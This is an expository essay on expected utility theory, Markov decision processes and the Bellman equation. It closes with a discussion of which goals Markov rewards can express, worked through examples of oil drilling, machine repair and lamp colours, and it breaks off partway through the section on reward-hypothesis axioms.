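# Expected utility and Markov decision processes as standards for sequential choice, and their limits for open-ended agents

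## Expected utility and choices made in sequence

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what each option will lead to. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person but sometimes a family, a firm or a state. The orthodox rule is to maximise expected utility. The agent gives every possible outcome a number for how much it wants that outcome, multiplies each number by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option and takes the option with the largest total. The Markov decision process (MDP) applies the same rule to long sequences of choices, in which each step changes the situation the agent faces at the next. Both models start from a fixed list of actions the agent could take. Real agents often have no such list, or keep gaining options that are not on it, and whether the models can still guide them depends on exactly what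 the models require.

Darren Bradley's *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* traces the rule to a gambling puzzle that the Chevalier de Méré put to Blaise Pascal, who proposed weighting each payoff by its probability. A bet that pays $10 on heads and costs $5 on tails is then worth 10 × ½ − 5 × ½ = $2.50, so one should take it. Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility, by which they meant something like a person's overall well-being, because an extra dollar does less for a millionaire than for someone with nothing. Averaging utilities still needed a justification, since one could instead guard against the worst case. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered this by starting with an agent's preferences and asking which preferences fit the averaging rule.

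### Lotteries, preferences and four axioms

An outcome is a description of how things turn out that includes everything that matters to the agent. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each, and a sure outcome counts as a lottery with probability 1. The prize in a lottery may itself be a lottery, in which case the probabilities multiply through until only outcomes remain.

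A preference is a comparison between two lotteries. Write A ≼ B when the agent finds B at least as good as A, A ≺ B when it finds B strictly better, and A ~ B when it finds them equally good. Write pA + (1 − p)C for the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The axioms, in nearly the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses, are these:

1. Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A, or both. The agent can rank any pair, ties included.
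2. Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
3. Continuity: if A ≼ B ≼ C, then for some p from 0 to 1, pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. Some gamble between the worse and the better lottery is exactly as good as the middle one.
4. Independence: for any C and any p above 0, A ≼ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≼ pB + (1 − p)C. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one leaves their ranking unchanged.

Continuity rules out an outcome so bad that no chance of it, however small, would be worth accepting for a modest gain. This sounds alarming when the outcome is death, because few people would say that they accept a chance of dying in return for $10. Yet the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a very small chance of dying.

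Independence rests on the idea that only one prize will arrive. If two lotteries share a 30% chance of C, then C gives no reason to favour either, and the comparison should depend on the remaining 70%. Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated this condition. According to Fishburn and Wakker's *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995), its absence caused great confusion until Edmond Malinvaud cleared it up in 1952. Jacob Marschak and John Nash had both already published the condition in 1950.

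The words "exactly when" in the fourth axiom depart slightly from the encyclopedia, which gives only the left-to-right implication. That implication alone is too weak. For example, an agent might prefer a sure trip to Cardiff to a sure trip to Amsterdam, but regard every other gamble between the two, even one with a 99% chance of Cardiff, as no better than a sure trip to Amsterdam. This agent satisfies the one-way version and the other three axioms, but no assignment of expected utilities fits its preferences.

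Some critics deny that rationality requires these axioms. Some hold that a rational agent may leave two options unranked, and others hold that the possibility of C can reasonably change how A compares with B.

### The theorem

Suppose that there are finitely many outcomes and that the agent has preferences over all lotteries on them. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is then an equivalence. The preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, a number for each outcome, such that

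A ≼ B exactly when EU(A) ≤ EU(B), where EU(A) = Σ p(o) · u(o).

Here the sum runs over the outcomes o, and p(o) is the probability of o under A. Another function u′ represents the same preferences if and only if u′ = a·u + b for some constants a and b, with a > 0, so u is unique up to positive affine transformation.

Peterson's *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem* derives utilities from an agent's preferences. It starts with a best and a worst outcome, which must exist because the list is finite and the agent can rank it. The best is assigned utility 1 and the worst 0. By continuity, every other outcome is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and its utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. For example, if Amsterdam is the worst holiday on offer, Cardiff is the best, and the agent is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a ¾ chance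 of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility ¾.

In any lottery over holidays, independence lets us swap each prize for its matching gamble without making the lottery better or worse. After all the swaps, only Cardiff and Amsterdam are left, and the total chance of Cardiff equals Σ p(o) · u(o), the lottery's expected utility. Independence also guarantees that a higher chance of Cardiff is better, so the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalises both the existence and the uniqueness of the utility function in Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step.

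Utilities, like temperature scales, are unique only up to affine change. Utilities of 0, ¾ and 1 for the three cities carry the same information as 1, 4 and 5, because both scales put Bangkok three quarters of the way from the worst city to the best. That ratio of distances is a fact about the agent's preferences, while the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. These numbers also can't be used to compare people, since two travellers with identical preferences over holidays and gambles on them might differ completely in how much a holiday matters to them.

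The theorem can apply to an agent that has no store of utility to consult. In Bradley's terms, an agent whose preferences meet the constraints *can be represented* as having numerical beliefs and desires, and decision theory need not presuppose that it has them. Bernoulli used utility to explain why a person would want one thing more than another, whereas in the von Neumann–Morgenstern construction the preferences come first and the numbers summarise them. Other numbers would summarise them equally well. For example, cubing every lottery's expected utility leaves the ranking the same, although the new numbers are no longer averages over outcomes. There is a separate dispute about what preferences are. Many economists identify them with dispositions to choose, while most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, take them to be judgments that explain choices.

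### Probabilities from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have stated probabilities, but most choices don't. Leonard Savage set out to derive the probabilities as well, in a 1954 book that he later revised. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, describes a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Each act has one consequence if the egg is good and another if it is rotten, so an act is a function from states of the world to consequences. Savage's best-known postulate about preferences among acts rests on what he called the sure-thing principle. By this principle, a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win, and would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win, should buy without knowing. Savage infers beliefs from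 choices between bets. If someone would rather receive a prize if it rains than receive the same prize if a coin lands heads, that person thinks rain is more likely than heads, provided that the choice would be the same for any other prize. A further postulate lets the agent divide the states as finely as it likes, which turns these comparisons into exact numbers. Together, the postulates yield a single probability function for the agent's beliefs and a utility function, unique up to affine change, such that the agent prefers acts with higher expected utility. The agent must rank a very large set of acts, including some that no one could perform, such as an act whose result is a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

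### A standard and a prediction

Savage distinguished an empirical and a normative reading of his postulates. He thought them "crude and shallow" as predictions of what people will do, though useful in limited settings. Read normatively, they are a test of consistency, like the rules of logic, and he wanted to use them chiefly to "police my own decisions". If he caught himself preferring *f* to *g*, *g* to *h* and *h* to *f*, he felt the discomfort of having contradicted himself, and on reflection he found that one of the three preferences had disappeared. He admitted that he had no real refutation to offer someone who felt no such discomfort.

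Evidence about behaviour therefore affects the two readings differently. The standard example comes from the economist Maurice Allais. The encyclopedia's version uses a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 on every ticket. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2–34 and $2,400 on the rest. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35–100 pay nothing under either option. Many people take the sure $2,400 in the first choice and the gamble on $2,500 in the second. If the utility of $0 is set at zero, the first preference implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function fits both preferences.

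Expected utility does not predict how these people choose. It may still be valid as a standard, since people also make mistakes in arithmetic and that is no reason to revise arithmetic. But this comparison is only as strong as the case for the axioms, and many people who choose this way stand by their choices after careful thought. The theorem cannot settle whether they should accept the axioms, because it assumes them. In what follows, it matters whether an agent merely fails to act as the model prescribes or has no reason, or no means, to do so.

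### From a sequence of choices to a single lottery

So far the agent chooses once, but in life choices lead to further choices. Savage treated the whole chain as one decision, made now, among complete plans. If the cook might spoil the omelet and then have to find another breakfast, "break into bowl" is not yet a full act. It has to be split into several acts, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast."

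Two definitions make this exact. A history is the full sequence of observations and actions up to a given time. A policy is a rule that fixes what to do after each history. Once the agent has settled on a policy, only chance is left to decide how things go. The probability of a complete history is zero if the policy would at some point have acted otherwise, and in every other case it is the product of the probabilities of the chance events along the way. Each policy thus induces a lottery whose prizes are complete histories, and the theorem applies to it as to any other:

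EU(policy) = Σ P(history given policy) · u(history).

Suppose a company is deciding whether to drill for oil, and its utility equals money. Drilling now yields 100 with probability 0.4 and −50 otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 10. Walking away yields 0. The company can also pay 5 for a test that reveals with certainty whether there is oil before it decides. It therefore has six policies: drill now, walk away, or test and follow one of the four possible plans for whether to drill after each result.

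| Policy | Result if there is oil (0.4) | Result if there is none (0.6) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk away | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drill now | 100 | −50 | 10 |
| Test, then drill whatever the news | 95 | −55 | 5 |
| Test, then drill only on good news | 95 | −5 | 35 |
| Test, then drill only on bad news | −5 | −55 | −35 |
| Test, then never drill | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The best policy, worth 35, is to test and then drill only if the news is good. Listing every policy is practical when there are six, but it soon becomes impractical because each new observation multiplies the number of policies. Backward induction avoids listing them. It represents the problem as a decision tree, in which some forks are the agent's choices and others are chance events, and works backward from the end points. The value of an end point is the utility of its history. The value of a chance fork is the probability-weighted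 average of the values that follow it. The value of a choice fork is the highest of the values that follow it, because the agent will take that branch.

In the drilling tree, the last choices come after the test. If the news is good, drilling gives 95 and stopping gives −5, so that fork is worth 95. If it is bad, drilling gives −55 and stopping gives −5, so that fork is worth −5. Testing therefore has an expected value of 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × (−5) = 35. At the first fork, drilling at once is worth 10 and walking away is worth 0, so the company tests.

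The procedure finds the best policy because a policy's value is a weighted sum of the values of its branches. A better choice after good news raises the total without changing the bad-news branch, so the agent can improve each branch separately. This relies on the independence axiom, which implies that what would have happened on one branch has no bearing on what to do on the other.

In the same tree, the best policy with a free test would bring in 40, so the company should pay up to 30 for a test. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that maximises expected utility and revises its probabilities in the standard way never expects to lose by looking at free evidence. This is because the agent can always choose a policy that ignores the evidence, such as "drill whatever the news" in the table, so it can do at least as well as an agent without the test.

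### What the method presupposes

Working backwards requires the agent to know now how it will rank the end points later, and that ranking must not change. The encyclopedia's example is Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens and then sail home. If he sailed unbound, he would hear their song, change his mind and stay on the island forever. A naive Ulysses chooses to sail unbound because he plans to continue home, but he doesn't carry out the plan. A sophisticated Ulysses predicts that he would stay on the island, so he has the crew tie him to the mast. His reasoning is sound, but he still gets an outcome he likes less than sailing home unbound, which was also in the decision tree. When the ranking is fixed, the agent will be willing to carry out the policy that looked best at the outset at every later choice.

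The agent must also know the outcome at the end of each branch, and the tree must contain every branch. Savage thought that ignorance of consequences was easy to handle. A cook who does not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet can count four states of the world instead of two, by combining whether the egg is rotten with whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. This method works whenever the agent can name what it is unsure of. But if drilling might cause a kind of accident that nobody at the company has ever thought of, the tree has no branch for it, and the actual value of testing may differ from the 35 calculated from the diagram. Savage found the demand to survey every policy for a whole life "utterly ridiculous", and thought it beyond human power even for a picnic or a game of chess. He still kept the principle, but applied it to simplified problems that a person selects by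 judgment and experience. He could give no general rule for selecting them.

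## The Markov decision process

The drilling company had six policies and a tree that ended after two choices. A factory owner who decides every week whether to repair a machine faces a tree with no end, so she has no last choice to work backward from. Even if she stopped after 50 weeks, two possible events a week would produce 2⁵⁰ histories, about a quadrillion. An MDP makes such problems manageable by assuming that any two histories that leave the machine in the same condition are followed by the same available choices, probabilities and payoffs. The owner can then work out one decision for each condition instead of one for each history.

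### The five parts of the model

An MDP consists of:

- a set S of states;
- for each state s, a set A(s) of actions available there;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s;
- rewards r(s, a), the number the agent receives at that step;
- a discount factor γ, from 0 to 1, by which the agent multiplies value that arrives one step later.

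In *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, Blackwell (1962) describes a process in which we observe a system's state each day and choose an action from a finite set. We then receive an income that depends on the state and the action, and the system moves at random to its next state. A unit of income n days from now is worth γⁿ today.

The Markov assumption is that the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state, so knowing the earlier history would not improve the prediction. *Markov Decision Problems*, a set of course notes, traces this idea of a state to classical mechanics. Nobody can predict where a ball will go from a photograph of it in mid-air, because it could be rising or falling. Knowing both its position and its momentum is enough to make the prediction, regardless of how the ball got there. Whether a process has the Markov property therefore depends on what the modeller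 includes in the state.

Suppose the owner's machine has two states, good and worn. A good machine earns 10 a step and wears out with probability 0.2. When it is worn, she can keep running it, in which case it earns 4 and stays worn, or she can repair it, which costs 5 and makes it good at the next step. The value of a policy π from a state s is the expected discounted sum of its rewards:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

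If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, this sum is finite even though the process never ends. For this machine, it can't exceed 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 at γ = 0.9. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) interprets the discount factor as an assumption that the process stops at each step with probability 1 − γ. An owner with γ = 0.9 would then expect the business to last about ten steps, and one with γ = 0.5 would expect it to last two.

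### The Bellman equation

Richard Bellman called his method for such problems dynamic programming. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) pointed out that listing every possible sequence of decisions demands far more information than anyone needs to act. A rule that gives the decision for the current state is enough. His "principle of optimality" is that, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal from the resulting state.

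Let V\*(s) be the most that any policy can earn from state s. The principle then gives the Bellman optimality equation:

V\*(s) = max over a in A(s) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V\*(s′) ].

The bracketed term is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. The equation is one step of backward induction, except that V\* appears on both sides because there are no end points whose values the agent already knows.

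For the machine, there is one equation per state:

V(good) = 10 + γ[0.8 · V(good) + 0.2 · V(worn)]

V(worn) = the larger of 4 + γV(worn) and −5 + γV(good).

Suppose γ = 0.9 and repairing the worn machine is best. Substituting V(worn) = −5 + 0.9 · V(good) into the first equation gives V(good) = 9.1 + 0.882 · V(good), so V(good) is about 77.1 and V(worn) about 64.4. Running the worn machine for one more step and then repairing it is worth 4 + 0.9 × 64.4, or about 62.0. This is less than 64.4, so the owner should repair the machine immediately.

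At γ = 0.5 the owner should not repair the worn machine. Running it for ever is worth 4/(1 − 0.5) = 8, which makes a good machine worth 18, so a repair would be worth only −5 + 0.5 × 18 = 4. Repairing leaves her 9 worse off in that step than running the machine, and she recovers this only through later earnings. The two options are equally good when γ is 15/22, or about 0.68.

### Value iteration

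Guessing the best policy and checking it is easy when there are only two candidates. Value iteration works for any finite MDP. Start with any guess at the values, such as zero everywhere, and put it into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The left-hand side gives a new guess, which goes back into the right-hand side. One pass through all the states is a sweep. The first few sweeps for the machine at γ = 0.9 go as follows:

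| Sweep | Good | Worn | Better action when worn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | Run |
| 2 | 17.9 | 7.6 | Run |
| 3 | 24.3 | 11.1 | Repair |
| 4 | 29.5 | 16.8 | Repair |
| Limit | 77.1 | 64.4 | Repair |

If the starting guess is zero, the numbers after k sweeps are the most the owner could earn in k steps. A repair doesn't pay if she has one or two steps left, but it pays slightly if she has three.

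The values converge because each sweep shrinks errors. Suppose two guesses, U and V, differ by at most d in any state. For a given action, the reward is the same under both guesses, and the averages of the next states' values differ by at most d. After discounting, the two estimates of the action's value differ by at most γd. The best action's value also differs by at most γd, because if the best action under V is worth x, the same action is worth at least x − γd under U, and the same holds with U and V exchanged. So a sweep shrinks the gap between any two guesses to at most γ times its previous size.

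Mathematicians call such an operation a contraction. In lecture slides, Szepesvari (2024) applies Banach's fixed-point theorem, by which repeating a contraction leads to the same limit from any starting point. The limit is the only set of values that a sweep leaves unchanged, so it is the only solution of the Bellman equation. There can't be two solutions, because a sweep would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged.

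This also bounds how long the calculation takes. If the values start at zero, the largest initial error for the machine is 77.1, and after k sweeps the error is at most 0.9ᵏ × 77.1. This bound falls below 0.1 after 64 sweeps. At γ = 0.5, eight sweeps are enough. The owner can often stop much earlier because, as Murphy notes, nearly correct values already yield a nearly optimal policy. In the table, the right action appears at the third sweep, when both values are still more than 50 too low.

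### Why the best policy needs only the current state

The Bellman equation compares one action at a time, but a policy could be much more complicated. The owner might keep a log of every past breakdown and repair, or toss a coin. To show that none of this helps, let V be the solution of the Bellman equation and take any policy at all. Whatever action it chooses first, the reward plus the discounted expected value of V at the next state is at most V(s), because V(s) is the maximum over actions. The same is true at the second step and at every later one. After n steps this gives:

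E[discounted rewards from the first n steps] + γⁿ · E[V(state after n steps)] ≤ V(s).

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no policy earns more than V(s) in total. Now consider a policy that always takes, for each state, one fixed action that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation. For this policy each inequality is an equality, so it earns exactly V(s) from every starting state. It is therefore optimal, and V equals V\*. It is also deterministic, meaning that it does not choose actions at random, and stationary, meaning that its choice depends only on the current state.

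Under the Markov property, the chances of what comes next depend only on the current state and action, whatever the history, so the owner's log contains nothing that would improve her choice. If worn machines broke down more often after their third repair, the log would matter, and the number of past repairs would have to be part of the state.

### Bellman, Howard and Blackwell

The theory grew out of problems like the owner's. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, considered a machine with several possible sources of failure, some of them hidden. At each stage, its operator could keep producing, inspect one of the sources or replace a part without inspecting it. The state listed how many items the machine had made since each source was last inspected. Bellman sought the lowest long-run cost per item, without discounting. He proved that, under certain conditions on the transition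 probabilities, the best total over N steps grows in proportion to N.

Howard (1960) presented a second method, policy iteration, which came out of work for the retailer Sears, Roebuck and Company. Howard (2002) recalled that he suspected the best policy could be found directly, without value iteration, and spent about six months on the problem. The Sears work was proprietary, so he had to illustrate the method with artificial examples, including the toymaker used throughout the 1960 book.

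Policy iteration starts with any policy and calculates its exact value in every state by solving a set of linear equations. It then switches, in each state, to the action that is best given those values, and repeats. Suppose the owner starts with the policy of never repairing, at γ = 0.9. A good machine is then worth 61.4 and a worn one 40. By these values, repairing a worn machine is worth −5 + 0.9 × 61.4, or about 50.3, which is more than 40, so she switches to repairing. No further switch improves the new policy, which has values of 77.1 and 64.4, so the method stops. It always stops in a finite MDP, because each round before the last finds a strictly better policy and there are only finitely many deterministic stationary policies.

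Blackwell credited Howard with solving the discounted problem for finitely many states and actions, and then studied the case without discounting, which he found substantially more difficult. Without discounting, the total reward can be infinite under every policy. Repairing the machine earns a long-run average of 7.5 a step and running it worn earns only 4, but the undiscounted totals of both policies are infinite. Blackwell treated the undiscounted case as the limit of discounted problems as γ approaches 1.

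### When the agent cannot see the state

So far the owner could see whether her machine was worn. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent doesn't see the state but receives observations whose probabilities depend on it. The history matters again, because past observations are evidence about the present state. The standard solution is to replace the hidden state with a belief state, which consists of the probabilities the agent assigns to the possible states given everything it has observed and done.

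Suppose that the owner sees only the items that the machine makes, and that 10% of a good machine's items are defective, compared with 50% of a worn machine's. She knows that the machine was good yesterday, so before looking at today's first item she gives a probability of 0.2 to its being worn. If the item is defective, Bayes' rule raises this probability to

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.56.

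If the item is perfect, the probability falls to about 0.12. She needs only the current probability, her action and the next observation for her next update. The belief therefore has the Markov property, even though the observations do not. The reward for an action is its average over the hidden states, so running the machine at a belief of 0.56 earns an expected 0.44 × 10 + 0.56 × 4, or about 6.6. Beliefs, actions, update probabilities and average rewards make up an ordinary MDP, so the Bellman equation applies.

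But the new MDP is far larger. Two hidden states become a continuous range of probabilities from 0 to 1, and a thousand hidden states would need a list of a thousand probabilities. Murphy calls the exact calculation "wildly intractable", and practical methods approximate it. Sometimes a simpler summary is available, such as the list of item counts in Bellman's factory problem. The operator couldn't see the failures but could work out their probabilities from the counts.

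The same approach works if the agent doesn't know the probabilities in the model. An owner who is unsure whether machines wear out at a rate of 0.2 or 0.4 can include the true rate in the hidden state and learn about it by watching the machines. In Murphy's example, a gambler faces slot machines with unknown payout rates, and the belief state combines the gambler's initial opinion with a count of wins and losses on each machine. The best policy over beliefs also determines when to try an unfamiliar machine to learn about it. Savage handled the cook's ignorance about omelets in the same way, and both approaches work only if the agent can name what it is unsure of.

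### What an MDP adds to expected utility

Choosing a policy for its expected sum of rewards is a case of maximising expected utility, as Murphy observes. It is the case in which the utility of a history has the form

u(history) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and in which the current state is a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary that predicts the future as well as the whole history does. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, describe the state as a bundle of information that is sufficient for the next reward and for the probabilities of the next such bundle.

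Neither condition follows from the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Suppose the owner must have 500 by the end of the year to pay a debt, and cares about nothing else. Her preferences can satisfy all four axioms, with a utility of 1 for histories in which she can pay and 0 for the rest. But another 10 is worth a great deal to her if she has 495 and nothing if she has 600, so assigning a fixed reward to each combination of machine condition and action can't reproduce her utilities. A further axiom, which bears on what goals a reward can express, determines which preferences fit a sum of rewards.

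The modeller can fix this by adding her running total and the date to the state. The reward is then 1 at the end of the year if the total is at least 500, and 0 at every other step. Failures of the Markov property have a similar remedy. As Murphy remarks, the Markov assumption loses no generality, because the state can always be expanded to include the entire past. But an agent whose state is its entire history never visits the same state twice. Its MDP is equivalent to the original decision tree, and knowing what to do in one state no longer determines what to do in another. The practical advantage of an MDP therefore depends on whether some short summary of the past is sufficient, which is an empirical question. If it isn't, a policy based on the summary can be worse than one that uses the full history.

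### What the proofs assume about actions

Abel and colleagues write that every MDP has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary. This is true for finite MDPs but false without some restriction on the action set. The existence proof needs the restriction because the optimal policy takes an action that *attains* the maximum value, and otherwise there may be no such action. The argument that sweeps shrink errors works without the restriction, since it can use the supremum, the least number that no action's value exceeds, in place of the maximum.

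In his 1954 paper, Bellman replaced the maximum with a supremum for infinite processes and noted that one must then show that some choice attains it. His 1957 paper says that this holds if the choices are finite in number, or if they form a closed and bounded region over which the rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously. Harrison (1972), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Rewards*, allowed the actions to be countably infinite, meaning that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Under his conditions on the rewards, for any positive margin there is a stationary policy whose value is within that margin of the best possible. If the action set is finite, some stationary policy is optimal.

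The mathematics also assumes that someone can write down A(s) for every state before the calculation begins, and that the agent is aware of every action in it. An action set can violate these assumptions in four ways, which call for different responses.

There may be too many actions to examine. If the machine has 100 parts and the owner can replace any combination of them, she has 2¹⁰⁰ possible repairs, or about 10³⁰. The set is finite, so the theorem still applies and a best policy exists. But she does not have time to find it by comparing every repair, and whether a faster method exists is a question about computation.

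With infinitely many actions, there may be no best one. Suppose that a repair works if the owner pays 5 + 1/n for any whole number n, but not if she pays exactly 5. The supremum of what she can earn from a worn machine at γ = 0.9 is still 64.4, but no policy achieves it, because she could always have paid slightly less. She can still get as close to 64.4 as she likes, as in Harrison's result.

The agent may not have thought of every available action. Suppose that a dealer would pay 70 for the worn machine, but the owner has never thought of selling it. Her model is finite, her calculation is correct, and repairing is the best policy in the model. She still loses at least 5.6 by following it, and nothing in the calculation reveals this. A belief state doesn't help, since she has no probability for an option that she isn't considering. The dealer could write down the larger action set and show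 that her policy is not the best one available.

Finally, there may be actions that nobody can list beforehand. A supplier might invent a new kind of repair next year, using materials that don't yet exist. The owner could add an action called "use whatever turns up", but neither she nor the dealer could say what it would cost or what state it would lead to. When an agent simply hasn't thought of an action, an informed observer can calculate what the agent is missing. Here no observer knows the full set of actions either, so at the time of the choice nobody can calculate the optimal value to compare her policy with.

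## Reward and the goals it can express

The factory owner who needs 500 by the end of the year has a utility function, but it cannot be written as a sum of fixed rewards for each combination of machine condition and action. Her case is relevant to a claim that underlies reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from experience how to earn reward. This claim, Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number the agent receives at each step. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out to make the hypothesis precise in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. If Sutton is right, a designer could pursue any goal with the methods that solved the owner's repair problem.

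It is easy to make the hypothesis true in one sense. Suppose an agent satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for lotteries over histories, so that it has a utility function u, and set the utility of the empty history at zero. Whenever a step t follows a history h, pay the agent

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

The intermediate terms cancel, so the rewards along any history add up to its utility. But calculating this reward requires remembering everything that has happened, and the Bellman equation needs a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step. This raises the question of which preferences a Markov reward can express.

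### Rewards that rank policies

Suppose the goal is for the agent to follow one particular policy, which prescribes one action in each state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that a designer can then give a reward of +1 whenever the agent takes the prescribed action and −1 otherwise.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three kinds of goal a designer might have: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of histories of a fixed length. For each kind, they found a finite environment and a goal in it that no Markov reward captures.

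One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each state. Imagine a night guard who walks back and forth between two rooms and lights either a red or a blue lamp in each. The designer wants the colours to differ. The guard changes rooms at every step whatever the colour, so a policy that uses colour c in the first room and d in the second has the value

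V(c, d) = [r(first room, c) + γ · r(second room, d)] / (1 − γ²).

It follows that

V(red, blue) + V(blue, red) = V(red, red) + V(blue, blue),

because each side contains the reward for each colour in each room exactly once. If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no reward for rooms and colours will do.

A designer who objects only when both lamps are blue can rank the all-blue policy last by giving a higher reward for red in both rooms. But then the other three policies won't all have the same value. If she also wants those three to be equal, the equation implies that the all-blue policy has the same value too.

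Another of the paper's examples is an agent on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one. Inexpressible goals do not seem rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They warn that these trends may depend on the environments they chose. They also proved that some goals remain inexpressible even if the designer can choose the discount factor or the transition probabilities along with the reward.

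Their algorithm takes any finite environment and any goal of these kinds, and either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It runs in polynomial time by solving a set of linear inequalities. But the designer has to know the environment, because a goal may be expressible in each of two environments even when no single reward expresses it in both.

Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals by policies, because a goal that already specifies what to do in each state leaves the agent nothing to work out. They also set aside one of the 2021 counterexamples, in which the designer prefers one of two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Both policies produce the same histories, so anyone who cares about what happens should be indifferent between them. The example of the guard's lamps is harder to set aside, because its policies produce different histories.

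### Discount factors that vary

An ordinary MDP uses the same discount factor at every step. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) argues that this is too restrictive, using the example of someone who will walk forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The walker can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up, and Pitis also assigns utilities to four routes that include jumps. No MDP with three states and a fixed discount factor below 1 fits all of these utilities. At γ = 0.9, rewards that fit the high path and the four mixed routes would give the low path a utility of −30 and the middle path −20, so the middle path would wrongly rank above the low one.

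With a fixed discount factor γ, adding the same step before two possible futures shrinks the difference between their values by the same proportion, whatever the step is. But the discount should sometimes depend on the step. For example, if γ is the probability that the process continues, as in Murphy's interpretation, it should be lower for a step that might bankrupt the business than for a quiet week.

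Pitis starts from preferences over pairs of a state and a policy to follow from there. To the four usual axioms he adds three about sequences. The agent is indifferent between policies that produce the same process, its ranking of plans for the next step does not change when it takes the current action, and a policy's utility is the limit of the utilities of policies that copy it for longer and longer. If U(s, a, π) is the utility of taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards, these axioms imply

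U(s, a, π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, π)].

Here Γ is a discount factor that depends on the state and action. It can exceed 1 for some steps, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. According to *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, every MDP with a fixed discount factor satisfies the seven axioms, but the cliff walker satisfies them too, so the axioms don't imply a fixed factor.

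A fixed discount factor γ is still enough for finding a best policy. Pitis proves that some MDP with a fixed γ has optimal values that match the true utilities. The reward for each action is the best utility available from it minus γ times the expected best utility from the next state. Calculating these rewards requires already knowing the best utilities, and the MDP may assign wrong values to policies that aren't optimal.

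Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached a similar formula by adding a single axiom to the usual four. Under their memorylessness axiom, the agent ranks two futures that start from the same state in the same way, whatever led up to that state. Write t·h for a step t followed by a history h. The utility function then satisfies

u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t) · u(h),

where m(t) is a positive multiplier. Suppose new glasses cost 3 and make every later sight worth twice as much. Buying them has a reward of −3 and a multiplier of 2, so it turns a holiday worth 10 into a future worth 17.

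Removing the multiplier, so that utility is a plain sum of rewards, requires a stronger axiom called additivity. It lets the agent optimise each part of a history separately and ignore the parts that are already fixed. The glasses violate additivity because their value depends on which holiday comes afterwards. A still stronger axiom suits goals like winning at chess, where only the final position matters. Under this axiom, each state has a potential, and the utility of a history is the potential of its last state minus that of its first. The axiom does not suit figure skating, because the judges score the whole routine.

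### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues drop the requirement that the agent can see a Markov state and work with histories of observations and actions. They turn Sutton's sentence into mathematics with four assumptions:

- A goal is a preference relation over lotteries on finite histories, and it makes no reference to the environment.
- An agent weakly prefers one policy to another in a given environment if, from some time onwards, the first always produces a lottery over histories that is at least as good.
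- The sum of rewards may use a different discount factor γ(t), from 0 to 1, for each kind of step, and one policy is at least as good as another if its expected sum is at least as large from some time onwards.
- The hypothesis is true if, for every goal, some r and γ rank the policies exactly as the goal does.

Comparing policies by which one eventually stays ahead lets the same definition cover discounted sums, undiscounted sums and long-run averages. It can also leave two policies unranked. If one policy's running total alternates between 1 and −1 for ever and the other's stays at 0, neither permanently takes the lead.

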